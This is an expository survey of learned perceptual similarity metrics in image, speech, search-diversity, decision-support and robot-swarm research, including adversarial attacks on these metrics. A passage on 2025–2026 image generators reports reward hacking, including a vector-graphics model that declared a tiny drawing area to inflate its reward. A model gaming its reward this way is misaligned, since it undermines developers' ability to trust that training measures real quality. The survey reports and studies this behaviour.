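Some programs need extra work before they can be trained against a learned metric. Compression rounds numbers to a few levels, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so developers replace it with a smooth approximation during training. Diffusion models build a picture from noise in many steps. *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) describes applying LPIPS to the model's current estimate of the finished picture. In *Flow to the Mode*, Sargent, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead send the gradient back through all eight of their model's steps, which takes much more computation.

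A low distance doesn't guarantee a good picture. Suppose a metric compares only the average brightness of two pixels, and both pixels in the original are 0.5. Starting from 0.2 and 1.0, gradient descent lowers both pixels equally until they reach 0.1 and 0.9. The average now matches the original's and the loss is zero, but one pixel is almost black and the other almost white.

### Eleven metrics as training losses

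Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, first checked 17 metrics for this problem. They started from random noise or a heavily compressed photograph and changed the pixels to bring the picture closer to the original according to each metric. Every metric's score improved greatly, but many of the final pictures looked worse than the starting picture. The metrics that produced these worse pictures discard information, so they can give very different pictures the same score.

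Ding and colleagues then used 11 metrics to train networks for four tasks, which were removing noise, removing blur, enlarging pictures fourfold and compressing them. They trained each of the 44 networks first to minimise the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between corresponding pixels, and then on its assigned metric. Twenty-five people compared the results on 20 photographs, viewing two versions at a time with the original between them and choosing the one of better quality. There were 4,400 pairs, and at least five people judged each one. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking for each task.

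No metric was best for every task. For removing noise, people preferred the networks trained with MAE and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. For the other three tasks, they preferred those trained with LPIPS and DISTS, a metric built on similar network features that tolerates swapping one patch of grass for another. Ding and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks. Blurring, shrinking and compression destroy detail that the network has to fill in, and LPIPS and DISTS encourage plausible texture. In noise removal, the same tendency can make a network keep some of the noise as if it were texture.

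The other metrics left characteristic faults in the pictures:

| Training loss | Typical fault | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | When several sharp originals are possible, something like their average is the safest guess |
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ripples along edges | The metrics depend heavily on local changes in brightness and neglect other features |
| MAD | White dots | The metric summarises the picture with too few statistics |
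| VIF | Exaggerated contrast | The metric scales its comparison using only the original's statistics |

GMSD has an especially obvious loophole. It measures how much the local error varies across the picture, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

### Predicting judgments and guiding an optimiser

A metric's accuracy on older test sets poorly predicted its usefulness as a loss. Of the ten metrics that Ding and colleagues checked on TID2013, a database of 3,000 artificially distorted pictures, VSI had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.89) and LPIPS the second lowest (0.67). Yet LPIPS was one of the two best losses for three tasks, while VSI produced severe ripples. MS-SSIM predicted ratings far better than MAE, but people showed no statistically significant preference for networks trained with MS-SSIM over those trained with MAE on any task.

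VSI's predictions were also poor on the new pictures. The correlation between its ranking of the 11 networks and the human ranking was at most 0.17 on any task, compared with 0.71 to 0.86 for LPIPS. One reason is that a metric is biased towards pictures optimised for it. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric also scored best on that metric, so the training metric can't provide an independent evaluation of the result.

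Testing on more realistic pictures helps, but a metric that does well on them can still fail as an optimisation objective. On QADS, a database of pictures enlarged by real programs, a metric called PieAPP matched people's judgements better than the 12 others tested. But optimising against it had failed to recover the original picture in the first experiment, so Ding and colleagues did not use it as a loss.

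Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six metrics like DISTS, each on a different network, and used each metric to train a program that enlarges pictures. One of the networks was VGG with random weights, which came last on every prediction benchmark. They also tried adding an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell the program's output from real photographs and the program is penalised when that network succeeds. The table gives the average score from four automatic quality models.

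| Network inside the metric | Metric loss alone | With adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, random weights | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| VGG | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| ResNet | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| CLIP | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| Swin | 57.9 | 61.9 |

Real photographs scored 64.4, and a program trained only on pixel differences scored 52.0. Without the adversarial loss, the random network worked better than four of the five trained ones, though only barely better than Swin. With the adversarial loss, the five trained networks worked almost equally well. This loss also greatly reduced the checkerboard patterns that the metrics alone tended to produce. However, no people judged these pictures, and the learned models that scored them could make errors.

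Prediction scores can also fail to show an improvement. *MILO* (2025) reports that training a quality metric on more original photographs, with fewer distortions of each, barely changed the usual correlations with human ratings but made the metric a better loss for removing noise.

### Errors that an optimiser finds

Rare errors have little effect on triplet accuracy but can decide the outcome of an optimisation. Suppose a metric wrongly assigns a distance of zero to one picture in a thousand. These errors would barely lower its score in a test on random pictures, but a search through 10,000 random pictures would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. Gradient descent can follow the metric's slope directly towards an error, even among pictures unlike any that people judged.

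Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, looked for pictures that look different but have a small LPIPS distance. They changed a source picture to resemble an unrelated one, while keeping the altered picture's LPIPS distance from the source no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting pictures looked completely different from the source, and their pixel distance from it was about 16 times that of the noisy copy. Kettunen and colleagues also estimated how much tiny changes of equal size in different directions increase the LPIPS distance. On average, a change in the most sensitive direction increased it about 100 million times as much as one in the least sensitive direction.

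The opposite error, a large distance between pictures that look the same, is also easy to produce. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that, for almost every picture in a test set, nearly invisible changes raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level at which people can normally see a difference.

Such changes can also reverse a metric's choices. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 triplets on which all the human judges had agreed from BAPPS, the dataset behind LPIPS. They changed each pixel in the closer picture by at most 1.5% of the brightness range. This reversed 78% or 88% of LPIPS's originally correct choices, depending on the network inside it, compared with 21% for DISTS and 24% for plain pixel distance. Some of the alterations designed for LPIPS also misled other metrics, so scoring a result with a second metric is only a partial safeguard.

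DreamSim is just as fragile. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) altered the reference pictures in NIGHTS, the dataset used to tune DreamSim, and measured each change by the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixel values. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.5 averages about a third of one brightness level out of 256. Changes of that size cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%, which is worse than guessing. At a distance of 2, agreement fell to 0.9%.

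These experiments deliberately searched for errors, so they show that the errors exist but not how often they occur in ordinary training. Kettunen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from using LPIPS to train networks to remove noise and enlarge pictures. Training usually worked, but with some network designs it produced strange results. This never happened with their more robust version of LPIPS, which also gave consistently slightly better results.

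### Metrics with limited sensitivity

That version, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and reductions in size to both pictures and averages the LPIPS distances. An adversarial alteration then has to work under many transformations at once. In the test with unrelated pictures, the result stayed within about three times the noisy copy's distance from the source, instead of 16 times. Agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2%, between the 68.7% and 70.1% of two versions of LPIPS, so the robustness did not reduce accuracy. A precise measurement requires at least 300 random transformations, but one per step is usually enough for training.

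LipSim offers a mathematical guarantee. Its encoder φ is built so that changing a picture by δ never moves its embedding by more than the size of δ:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

All embeddings have length 1, and the distance is D(x, r) = 1 − φ(x) · φ(r). Adding δ to x therefore changes D by (φ(x) − φ(x + δ)) · φ(r), which can't exceed ‖δ‖ because φ(r) has length 1.

The guarantee also covers triplet answers. If the reference is at distance 0.2 from one option and 0.3 from the other, and the two options' embeddings are 0.5 apart, no change to the reference smaller than (0.3 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse the answer.

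LipSim learned to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trained on NIGHTS with a triplet hinge loss. It agreed with 85.6% of human answers, over ten percentage points below DreamSim. For 62.9% of the test triplets, its answer was correct and no change of size 0.14 or less could reverse it. Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 increased this share to 66.4% but lowered agreement with humans to 82.9%.

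Limited sensitivity prevents an optimiser from reducing a large distance to zero with a tiny change, but it doesn't ensure that pictures a small distance apart look alike. For example, a metric that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality.

A later method greatly reduced the loss of agreement with people. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, trained CLIP to keep its embedding stable under the small image changes that disrupt it most, then tuned it on NIGHTS. The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS before and after each pixel is altered by up to about 1.6% of the brightness range.

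| Metric | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP, untuned | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP, untuned | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% |

This robustness is not guaranteed, unlike LipSim's. It is also much weaker on BAPPS, where the tuned model's agreement fell from 74.9% to 30.2%.

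Croce and colleagues also tested the encoders directly as objectives. They started with a plain grey image and altered it to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of a target photograph. Ordinary CLIP produced meaningless noise, while the robust version produced a recognisable picture of the same subject. Robust training therefore also reduced the errors that matter most when minimising a distance.

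### Speech

Learned metrics have improved speech programs, as judged by listening tests. For *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020), Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues collected about 55,000 pairwise judgments on Mechanical Turk. Listeners heard two short recordings of the same speech, one with added noise, echo, compression or other distortion, and said whether they were exactly the same. After each answer, an algorithm set the next distortion near the listener's estimated threshold for hearing a difference. Answers split almost evenly between "same" and "different".

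DPAM, the metric by Manocha and colleagues, measures the distance between two recordings by adding up weighted differences between their features at every layer of a neural network. A small classifier, trained together with the metric, predicts the listener's answer from this distance. The threshold for hearing a difference gives the distances a common unit, which triplet judgments don't provide. A similar network trained only to classify sounds predicted 77% of triplet answers about synthetic speech, compared with 70% for DPAM, but its distances correlated less with listeners' quality ratings (0.37 against 0.63). Manocha and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the order of the differences but not their size.

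They then trained a network to remove background noise, using DPAM as the loss. In comparisons on 600 recordings, listeners preferred this network's output to that of four other methods at every noise level. One of the four used the features of a sound classifier as its loss. The DPAM-trained network's advantage over that method was largest when the noise was already faint, which fits DPAM's training on barely audible differences.

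DPAM was less reliable for large differences, so in *CDPAM* (2021) Manocha, Jin and colleagues trained a new metric in three stages. They first used a contrastive objective to train an encoder to separate what was said from how the recording sounded, using about 100,000 automatically generated examples. They then trained the metric on the earlier same-or-different answers, and finally on about 30,000 triplet judgments on larger distortions. The correlation with ratings of speech after echo removal rose from 0.45 to 0.93, but triplet accuracy on recordings with subtle high-frequency differences fell from 88% to 76%.

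Manocha and colleagues used CDPAM to improve an existing noise-removal program and collected about 1,200 listener ratings for each version. PESQ is an older, hand-designed measure of speech quality.

| Version | Listener rating, 1 to 5 | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 2.61 | 1.97 |
| Original program | 3.73 | 3.01 |
| Trained with CDPAM as an added loss | 3.86 | 3.10 |
| Original program, then tuned on CDPAM | 4.07 | 3.06 |

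The version that listeners rated highest did not have the highest PESQ score. Neither speech study searched for recordings that would fool its metric, so the good results don't show that the metrics are robust. The best version started from a program that already worked, which may have kept its output close to familiar sounds.

### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Over-optimisation still occurs in recent image generators. Researchers often call it reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that worsens results on the goal itself. Sargent and colleagues encountered it when they trained an image compressor with a learned perceptual distance. The compressor exploited the metric's errors or training broke down when the distance had too much weight in the loss, and the compressor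 lost the perceptual quality it had gained earlier when the weight was too low. With a weight of 0.01, alongside the usual diffusion loss, it set a record on a standard measure of reconstruction quality.

DreamSim has had mixed results as a reward. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a model that writes drawing code to reproduce a picture. DreamSim worked poorly as the only reward, but combinations that included it tended to do better, and using all the rewards together worked best. The model also exploited a fault in the surrounding software that no improvement to DreamSim could have fixed. When the model declared a tiny drawing area, the program shrank both pictures before comparing them, which removed most of the differences and raised the reward. The researchers fixed this by always drawing at the original size.

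Images optimised against a learned loss can also lack details that the loss barely measures. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) finds that the decoders in common image generators lose fine detail such as camera noise, partly because the perceptual losses used to train them are insensitive to it. People may not notice, but the missing detail leaves a trace across the whole picture that automatic detectors can use.

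Reward models that score pictures without a reference have similar problems. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image generators, rewards for attractiveness lead to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt can distort objects.

A fixed metric can't learn from the new kinds of picture that optimisation produces. One response is to keep updating the reward as the generator changes. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does this with an adversarial reward based on DINO features, and reports better results across its tasks than the generator gave without this training. DINO learned from pictures without human similarity judgments, so this isn't a direct test of a metric like DreamSim, though DreamSim has the same weakness when it is kept fixed.

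## Choosing which images to show people

A learned metric can also help a program choose among existing images. This limits over-optimisation because the program can't create a new image that exploits the metric's errors, although it can still pick the candidate whose distances are most wrong. A search engine can use the metric's distances to find results that are far apart, and a diagnostic aid can use them to find past cases close to a new one.

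### Isolating the differences between people

A search for "bride" may return nine pictures of similar women. *Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) aims to make such results show a wider range of people. Choosing pictures that are far apart in a general image embedding doesn't reliably do this, since two pictures can be far apart just because one is a drawing. Sorting people by skin tone and gender misses other differences, such as whether a bride uses a wheelchair or wears traditional Chinese dress.

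The Google team started from CoCa, a network that places pictures and phrases in the same 1,408-dimensional space, with a picture often lying close to a phrase that describes it. They extracted the part of that space that concerns people as follows:

1. The chatbot Bard generated 100 nouns for people, such as "doctor", and a set of adjectives, such as "Buddhist".
2. CoCa computed a position for every adjective-noun phrase. Phrases with the same noun differ only in their adjectives, so the directions in which they vary most should reflect differences between people.
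3. The researchers kept 12 such directions, averaged over all the nouns.
4. They repeated the analysis with phrases that included a place, such as "bride at the beach", and removed three directions that tracked the background.

To check the result, they trained simple classifiers on the remaining numbers. Scores for telling apart pictures such as those of female and male doctors fell only from 97% to 91%, where guessing would score 50%. Scores for tasks such as telling indoor from outdoor pictures fell from 96% to 80%, so much of the background information remained.

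Demographic categories still influenced the choice of adjectives, because a focus group of 18 experts had first agreed on attributes to prioritise, including age, disability, religion and body type. But nobody had to label the pictures by category or decide how much each category should count.

### Fitting a linear map to human answers

The weighting came from odd-one-out judgments. Eight annotators, two each from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, looked at 30,000 triplets of pictures and chose the person who differed most from the other two. Each triplet received one answer from each country. In a pilot, the researchers also tried ratings of picture pairs, but annotators reacted to small differences such as hair colour and used the scale inconsistently.

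The four votes put some of the distances in order. A unanimous vote counts as an ordinary odd-one-out judgment. If three people pick A and one picks B, all three distances have an order: D(B,C) < D(A,C) < D(A,B). Srinivasan and colleagues then fitted a 12 × 12 table M that transforms the 12 numbers for each picture. For one triplet, they minimised

L = Σ max(0, D_near − D_far) + γ‖M − I‖₁ + λ‖M − I‖²

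where the first sum covers the pairs of distances that the votes put in order, I is the identity matrix, and ‖M − I‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the entries of M and I. The margin is zero, so only the other two terms, which keep M close to the identity, prevent collapse.

The final metric fit the annotators' answers poorly. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a held-out triplet as correct only if every distance was in the right order, and they report an error of 66.4%, or 33.6% correct. Random distances would get a third of triplets right when the votes only identify the closest pair, and a sixth when they rank all three distances. The metric may therefore have been little better than guessing on this test.

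### Picking nine pictures out of a hundred

The reranking method, maximal marginal relevance, starts with 100 search results and picks nine, one at a time. Each time, it takes the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − α) · relevance + α · average distance from the pictures already picked

where α sets the importance of variety. The distances are in standard units, with an average of 0 over typical pairs. Suppose candidate X has a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance of −0.4, while Y has 0.7 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, X wins by 0.77 to 0.69. With α = 0.5, Y wins by 0.65 to 0.25. The outcome therefore depends on the sizes of the distances, which triplet answers leave partly open.

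Averaging can also miss a gap in the selection. If the pictures already picked lie at 0 and 10 on a line, a new picture at 5 and a copy of the picture at 10 both have an average distance of 5. Scoring by distance to the nearest picked picture would rank the picture at 5 higher. Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that comparisons between individual pictures may not capture how people judge the variety of a whole set.

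Annotators compared the nine reranked pictures with the nine most relevant ones. The score is the percentage of "more diverse" answers minus the percentage of "less diverse" answers. One test set covered 96 occupations and included many drawings and pictures in which people were small. The other consisted mainly of close-up pictures of people from 100 searches. The researchers added extra results to this set to increase the variety available. The table shows the scores for α = 0.5.

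| Distances used for reranking | Occupations | Close-up pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.2 | 23.8 |
| Skin tone and gender | 31.2 | 42.1 |
| CoCa, all 1,408 dimensions | −30.5 | 55.6 |
| Human answers only, without the phrases | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Phrases only, without human answers | 28.2 | 52.2 |
| Phrases, then human answers | 57.9 | 53.9 |

CoCa did well on the set where nearly every picture was a close-up of a person, but badly on the set where variety could come from drawings and backgrounds instead. The full method did well on both sets. Human answers alone were not enough, perhaps because 16,896 entries of the map then had to be learned instead of 144.

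It is less clear how much the human answers helped beyond the phrases. They doubled the score on occupations, but when annotators directly compared results with and without them, the full method led by only 0.8 points on occupations and 1.3 on close-ups. With α = 0.7, the version without human answers had the higher average score against the original results, 64.1 to 60.2. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from isolating the person-related directions. The scores measure only variety, not how much the reranking reduced relevance.

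### Whose perception the metric represents

The same pool of eight people supplied the training answers and judged the results, so the evaluation shows that the reranking suits their idea of variety, but other viewers may disagree. None of the eight was from the United States, although the search terms were American. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group could not also represent differences in education, body shape or sexual orientation.

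The traits the annotators noticed would affect which people appear in the results. In 100 triplets, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender expression. The annotators chose the person who differed in gender expression in 81 triplets and the one who differed in skin tone in 11. In 12 other triplets, they consistently picked a person wearing a hijab over two people in Western clothes. A metric that reproduces these answers will do more to vary gender and dress than skin tone. A designer concerned with fair representation might weight these traits differently.

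A much larger study of faces suggests that annotators are not interchangeable. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments from 1,645 people and recorded who gave each answer. Their encoder computes one set of numbers x for each face, and each annotator a has a weight w between 0 and 1 for every dimension k. The similarity of faces i and j for that annotator is

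S_a(i, j) = Σ_k (w_ak · x_ik)(w_ak · x_jk)

When Andrews and colleagues randomly swapped the annotators on 80,300 test answers, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. This shows that people weigh facial features differently, but it doesn't measure how much personal weights improve on a single shared set. The weights also carried information about annotators' backgrounds. Given one annotator from each of the two largest national groups, a simple classifier could use their weights to identify which was which more than 85% of the time.

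People's backgrounds also affect other judgments of pictures. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that ethnic groups differed in how harmful they thought generated pictures were to themselves, but demographic differences were narrower when people rated harm to others.

Asking a more specific question reduces the ambiguity. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compare two sets of pictures on one named attribute, for example by counting the different backgrounds in each. But someone has to choose the attributes, which Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

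### Examples that help people classify a picture

In case-based decision support, a program shows a person past examples to help with a new case. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian and colleagues showed people a new picture with one labelled example from each of two classes and asked which class the new picture belonged to. The program did not reveal its own prediction. People who choose the class whose example looks more similar to the new picture will do well only if the distances the program uses to choose examples suit this strategy.

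An ordinary classifier's distances may not. Its training rewards it for separating butterflies from moths, and it can do so while placing two very different-looking moths side by side. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one network on class labels and human triplet judgments together:

L = λ · L_class + (1 − λ) · L_triplet

L_class is the sum of −log P over the labelled pictures, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct class. L_triplet is the triplet hinge loss with a margin of 1. The researchers set λ to 0.5, and values of 0.2 and 0.8 made no consistent difference in simulations.

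Liu and colleagues could have left the classifier unchanged and picked examples with a separate metric fitted only to human answers. But the examples would then have had little to do with how the classifier reached its prediction. They call this persuasion rather than justification.

They tested the method on two tasks with people recruited online in the United States:

- **Butterflies and moths:** 200 photographs of four species, with 4,000 triplet judgments from 80 people.
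- **Chest X-rays:** 3,166 images, half of them showing pneumonia, with 2,000 triplet judgments from 100 people without medical training.

Human similarity judgments sometimes conflict with the labels. In about 16% of the butterfly triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets, people found a picture from a different class more similar to the reference than one from the same class. Leaving out such answers lowered triplet accuracy on the butterfly task from 76.2% to 70.7% but led to better decisions in simulations.

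The table shows how often people chose the correct class.

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| One random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, combined training | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier's examples made people less accurate on butterflies than random examples did, even though the classifier was right 97.5% of the time. Combined training raised accuracy by 35 points on butterflies and 15 on X-rays.

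Greater visual similarity may explain only part of this gain. When people directly compared the examples from the predicted class, they judged those from combined training more similar 53.2% of the time for butterflies and 51.6% for X-rays. The X-ray result could be due to chance. The examples from the other class probably also contributed to the gain, but the direct comparison did not include them.

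The experiment also had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much the examples improved on people's own judgment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses earlier studies of this kind, recommends testing people unaided first. In those studies, explanations helped people detect deception, which they did badly on their own, but helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative.

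### Persuasive examples

A similar-looking example can also lead people to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues examined this with a deliberately one-sided pair of examples, the nearest from the class the classifier predicted and the farthest from the other class. If the distances match human perception, the first example looks like the new picture and the second does not, so people tend to follow the prediction.

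With combined training, this selection raised accuracy from 95.3% to 97.8% on butterflies and from 79.1% to 90.0% on X-rays. With the ordinary classifier, one-sided examples gave 79.5% and 77.0%. Liu and colleagues used the test only to measure how good the distances were. They advise against selecting examples this way in practice, because people would also follow the classifier's mistakes. This danger is hard to see in overall accuracy when a classifier is right about 97% of the time. The butterfly test set had 40 pictures, so 97.5% accuracy means one mistake.

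Their simulations show the problem more clearly. The task was to tell apart two fictional insects by head and body size. In one condition, the simulated person compared only tail length and texture, which were unrelated to species. One-sided examples still led to the right answer every time, but only because the program had the correct answer and chose the examples to match it.

With the nearest example from each class, accuracy in the same condition was 75.3% for the ordinary classifier and 60.3% for combined training on all the human answers. Removing the answers that conflicted with the labels raised accuracy for combined training to 75.9%. Learning human similarity can therefore make decisions worse when people look at the wrong features.

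In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond when a bird classifier is wrong. Sixty people decided whether to accept the classifier's identification of a bird. About half saw five examples of the predicted species, and the rest saw one example from each of the five most probable species. The study selected these examples using distances in the classifier's features, not human triplet judgements.

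| Correct decisions | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 22.3% | 49.3% |

Examples from several species more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but also made them reject more correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, and people's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. In ordinary use, the classifier was right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, showing them several species would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%. It would help only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time, or if missing an error were much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

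### Similar cases in medicine

Similar cases can also mislead radiologists, even when they help on average. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, gave 36 radiologists a tool that finds scans resembling a new one and shows their confirmed diagnoses. The radiologists were right 73.6% of the time with the tool available and 63.2% without it. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 48 cases and fell on nine. On three of those nine, it fell from two correct readings out of three to none.

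In *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) warn that even the most similar-looking case can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable. They also note that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the task, since a radiologist making a diagnosis may need a lesion with a similar shape, while one monitoring treatment needs a case that changed in a similar way. They found no commercial system of this kind for clinical radiology.

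Judgments from people without medical training are a weak basis for such a tool. Doctors who publish a case report often cite reports of similar patients. In *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) used these citations instead, collecting 86,144 pairs of clinically similar images. Training an existing medical image model on the pairs improved its search results in every category of scan, body part and diagnosis they tested. However, two images of the same disease can look quite different, so a reader may still not see why the model retrieved a particular case.

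## Robot swarms: searching for behaviour a person would call new

A learned metric can guide a search through existing images, but it can also guide a program that creates its own candidates, such as behaviours for a group of simple robots. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) set out to catalogue the collective behaviours that a given kind of robot can produce, without having to know in advance which ones are possible or interesting.

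### Four numbers, many behaviours

Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, posed the problem for a very simple robot. It has two wheels, no memory and one sensor, which only detects whether another robot is straight ahead. Four numbers therefore determine everything it does: the speeds of its left and right wheels when it sees another robot and when it doesn't. These four numbers are called the controller, and every robot in the swarm uses the same one.

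The behaviour a controller will produce is hard to predict. For example, *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023) describes a controller that runs a robot's wheels at −0.7 and 0.3 when it sees nothing, so that it turns sharply. When the robot sees another robot, it drives straight ahead at full speed. A swarm of these robots forms an evenly spaced, rotating circle.

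If each speed can take 21 values from −1 to 1, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers. A computer could simulate them all, but that is too many for a person to watch. The program must detect which behaviours differ so that it can show a person only a few.

Brown and colleagues sorted what they found into six classes:

- **Cyclic pursuit:** the robots form a rotating circle.
- **Aggregation:** they gather in one cluster.
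- **Dispersal:** they move away from each other.
- **Milling:** they chase each other around without forming a perfect circle.
- **Wall following:** they slide along the edge of the arena.
- **Random:** they never form a coherent pattern.

Only cyclic pursuit and aggregation were already known to be possible for robots this simple.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Evolutionary algorithms normally select the candidates that come closest to a goal. In a maze, this can favour robots that get stuck in a dead end near the exit. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, instead select the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already found. In this method, called novelty search, the score of a behaviour x is

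novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ D(x, bᵢ)

where the sum runs over the k earlier behaviours nearest to x.

Suppose k is 2 and the earlier behaviours lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line. A new behaviour at 0.5 scores (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, while one at 9 scores (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Once the program has stored the behaviour at 9, an exact copy of it scores only (0 + 4)/2 = 2. To keep scoring highly, the search therefore has to keep finding behaviours far from those already stored.

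For swarms, the method works as follows:

1. The program simulates a set of random controllers and computes an embedding of each behaviour.
2. It scores each behaviour for novelty and stores it in an archive.
3. It combines and randomly alters the controllers with the most novel behaviours to produce the next generation, then repeats the process.
4. At the end, a clustering algorithm divides the archive into groups and picks the most central behaviour in each. A person watches these and counts the distinct ones.

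Mattson and Brown ran this search for 100 generations of 100 controllers each. The distance D guides both the search and the final clustering. Lehman and Stanley stress that the choice of distance biases the search. In their maze experiment, D depended only on the robots' final positions, so two robots stuck in the same corner counted as alike however they got there.

Brown and colleagues computed D from five hand-designed features: the robots' average speed, how widely they are scattered, how much their distances from the group's centre vary, and two measures of rotation. These features can separate behaviours that a person would group together. Reversing the direction of a rotating circle changes the sign of both rotation measures, so clockwise and anticlockwise circles are far apart. With one clustering method, many of the small clusters contained only circles of different sizes and speeds.

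### Turning class labels into triplets

To get closer to human judgment, Mattson and Brown drew each simulation as a 50-by-50-pixel image of the robots' paths and trained an encoder to reduce it to five numbers. The encoder first learned, without human input, to place rotated and cropped copies of an image close together and other images further away. It then learned from human labels.

People didn't answer triplet questions. They assigned behaviours to classes, and the program built triplets from two behaviours in one class and one from another, which it used with the triplet loss. If there are N labelled behaviours and class c contains n_c of them, the number of triplets is

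Σ n_c (n_c − 1)(N − n_c)

because each behaviour can serve as the reference, any other member of its class as the similar item, and any behaviour outside the class as the dissimilar one.

For example, suppose a person labels 12 simulations, four each of cyclic pursuit, aggregation and dispersal. The formula gives 12 × 3 × 8 = 288 triplets. There are 660 possible triplet questions about these simulations, which divide up like this:

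| The two options | Questions | Answered by the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| One from the reference's class, one from another | 288 | Yes |
| Both from other classes | 336 | No |
| Both from the reference's class | 36 | No |

The number of triplets grows quickly with the number of labels. For example, 120 labels, with 20 simulations in each of six classes, give 228,000 triplets. But these triplets are far from independent. Choosing among three classes provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the 12 labels contain at most about 19 bits of information, even though they determine the answers to 288 yes-or-no questions. Bounds on the number of independently drawn triplets needed to learn a metric therefore don't apply to triplets made this way.

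The labels also don't show how similar the classes are to each other. A person would probably find milling more like cyclic pursuit than like dispersal, but the encoder can satisfy every triplet without reflecting this, as long as each class forms a compact cluster far enough from the others. This matters because the novelty score depends on the sizes of distances. A bigger problem is that novelty search is meant to find behaviours outside the known classes, where no label determines the encoder's output. If the encoder places a new behaviour among the circling ones, the new behaviour gets a low novelty score and the search is likely to abandon it.

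Treating "random" as a class makes the triplet loss pull together behaviours that may have nothing in common except that people find them dull. This helps the search because one incoherent swarm then earns little reward for differing from another. But it can also hide an unfamiliar pattern that resembles disorder.

### How much the human labels helped

Mattson and Brown compared their method with the five hand-designed features by counting the distinct behaviours among the cluster centres, averaged over the last ten generations. For the one-sensor robots, the learned metric yielded about 3% more. There are only six possible classes, including "random", so 3% is less than a fifth of one behaviour. The hand-designed features had been developed for these robots and left little room for improvement.

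For robots with two sensors, searching with the learned metric found 19% more behaviours than searching with the five designed features. This is better evidence for learning a metric, because the designers of those features did not have these robots in mind. The experiments also revealed two behaviours that nobody had reported for such simple robots: nested cycles, in which one circle of robots moves inside another, and concave paths. However, the search with the learned metric did not find the concave paths.

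It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from human judgment. Mattson and Brown say that people labelled a small fraction of the data, but don't give the number of training labels. They used another 200 labels for validation. They also used filters to favour controllers likely to produce something interesting. Some dull controllers are easy to recognise before any simulation. For instance, if the wheels run at the same speeds whether or not a robot sees another, the robots can't respond to each other.

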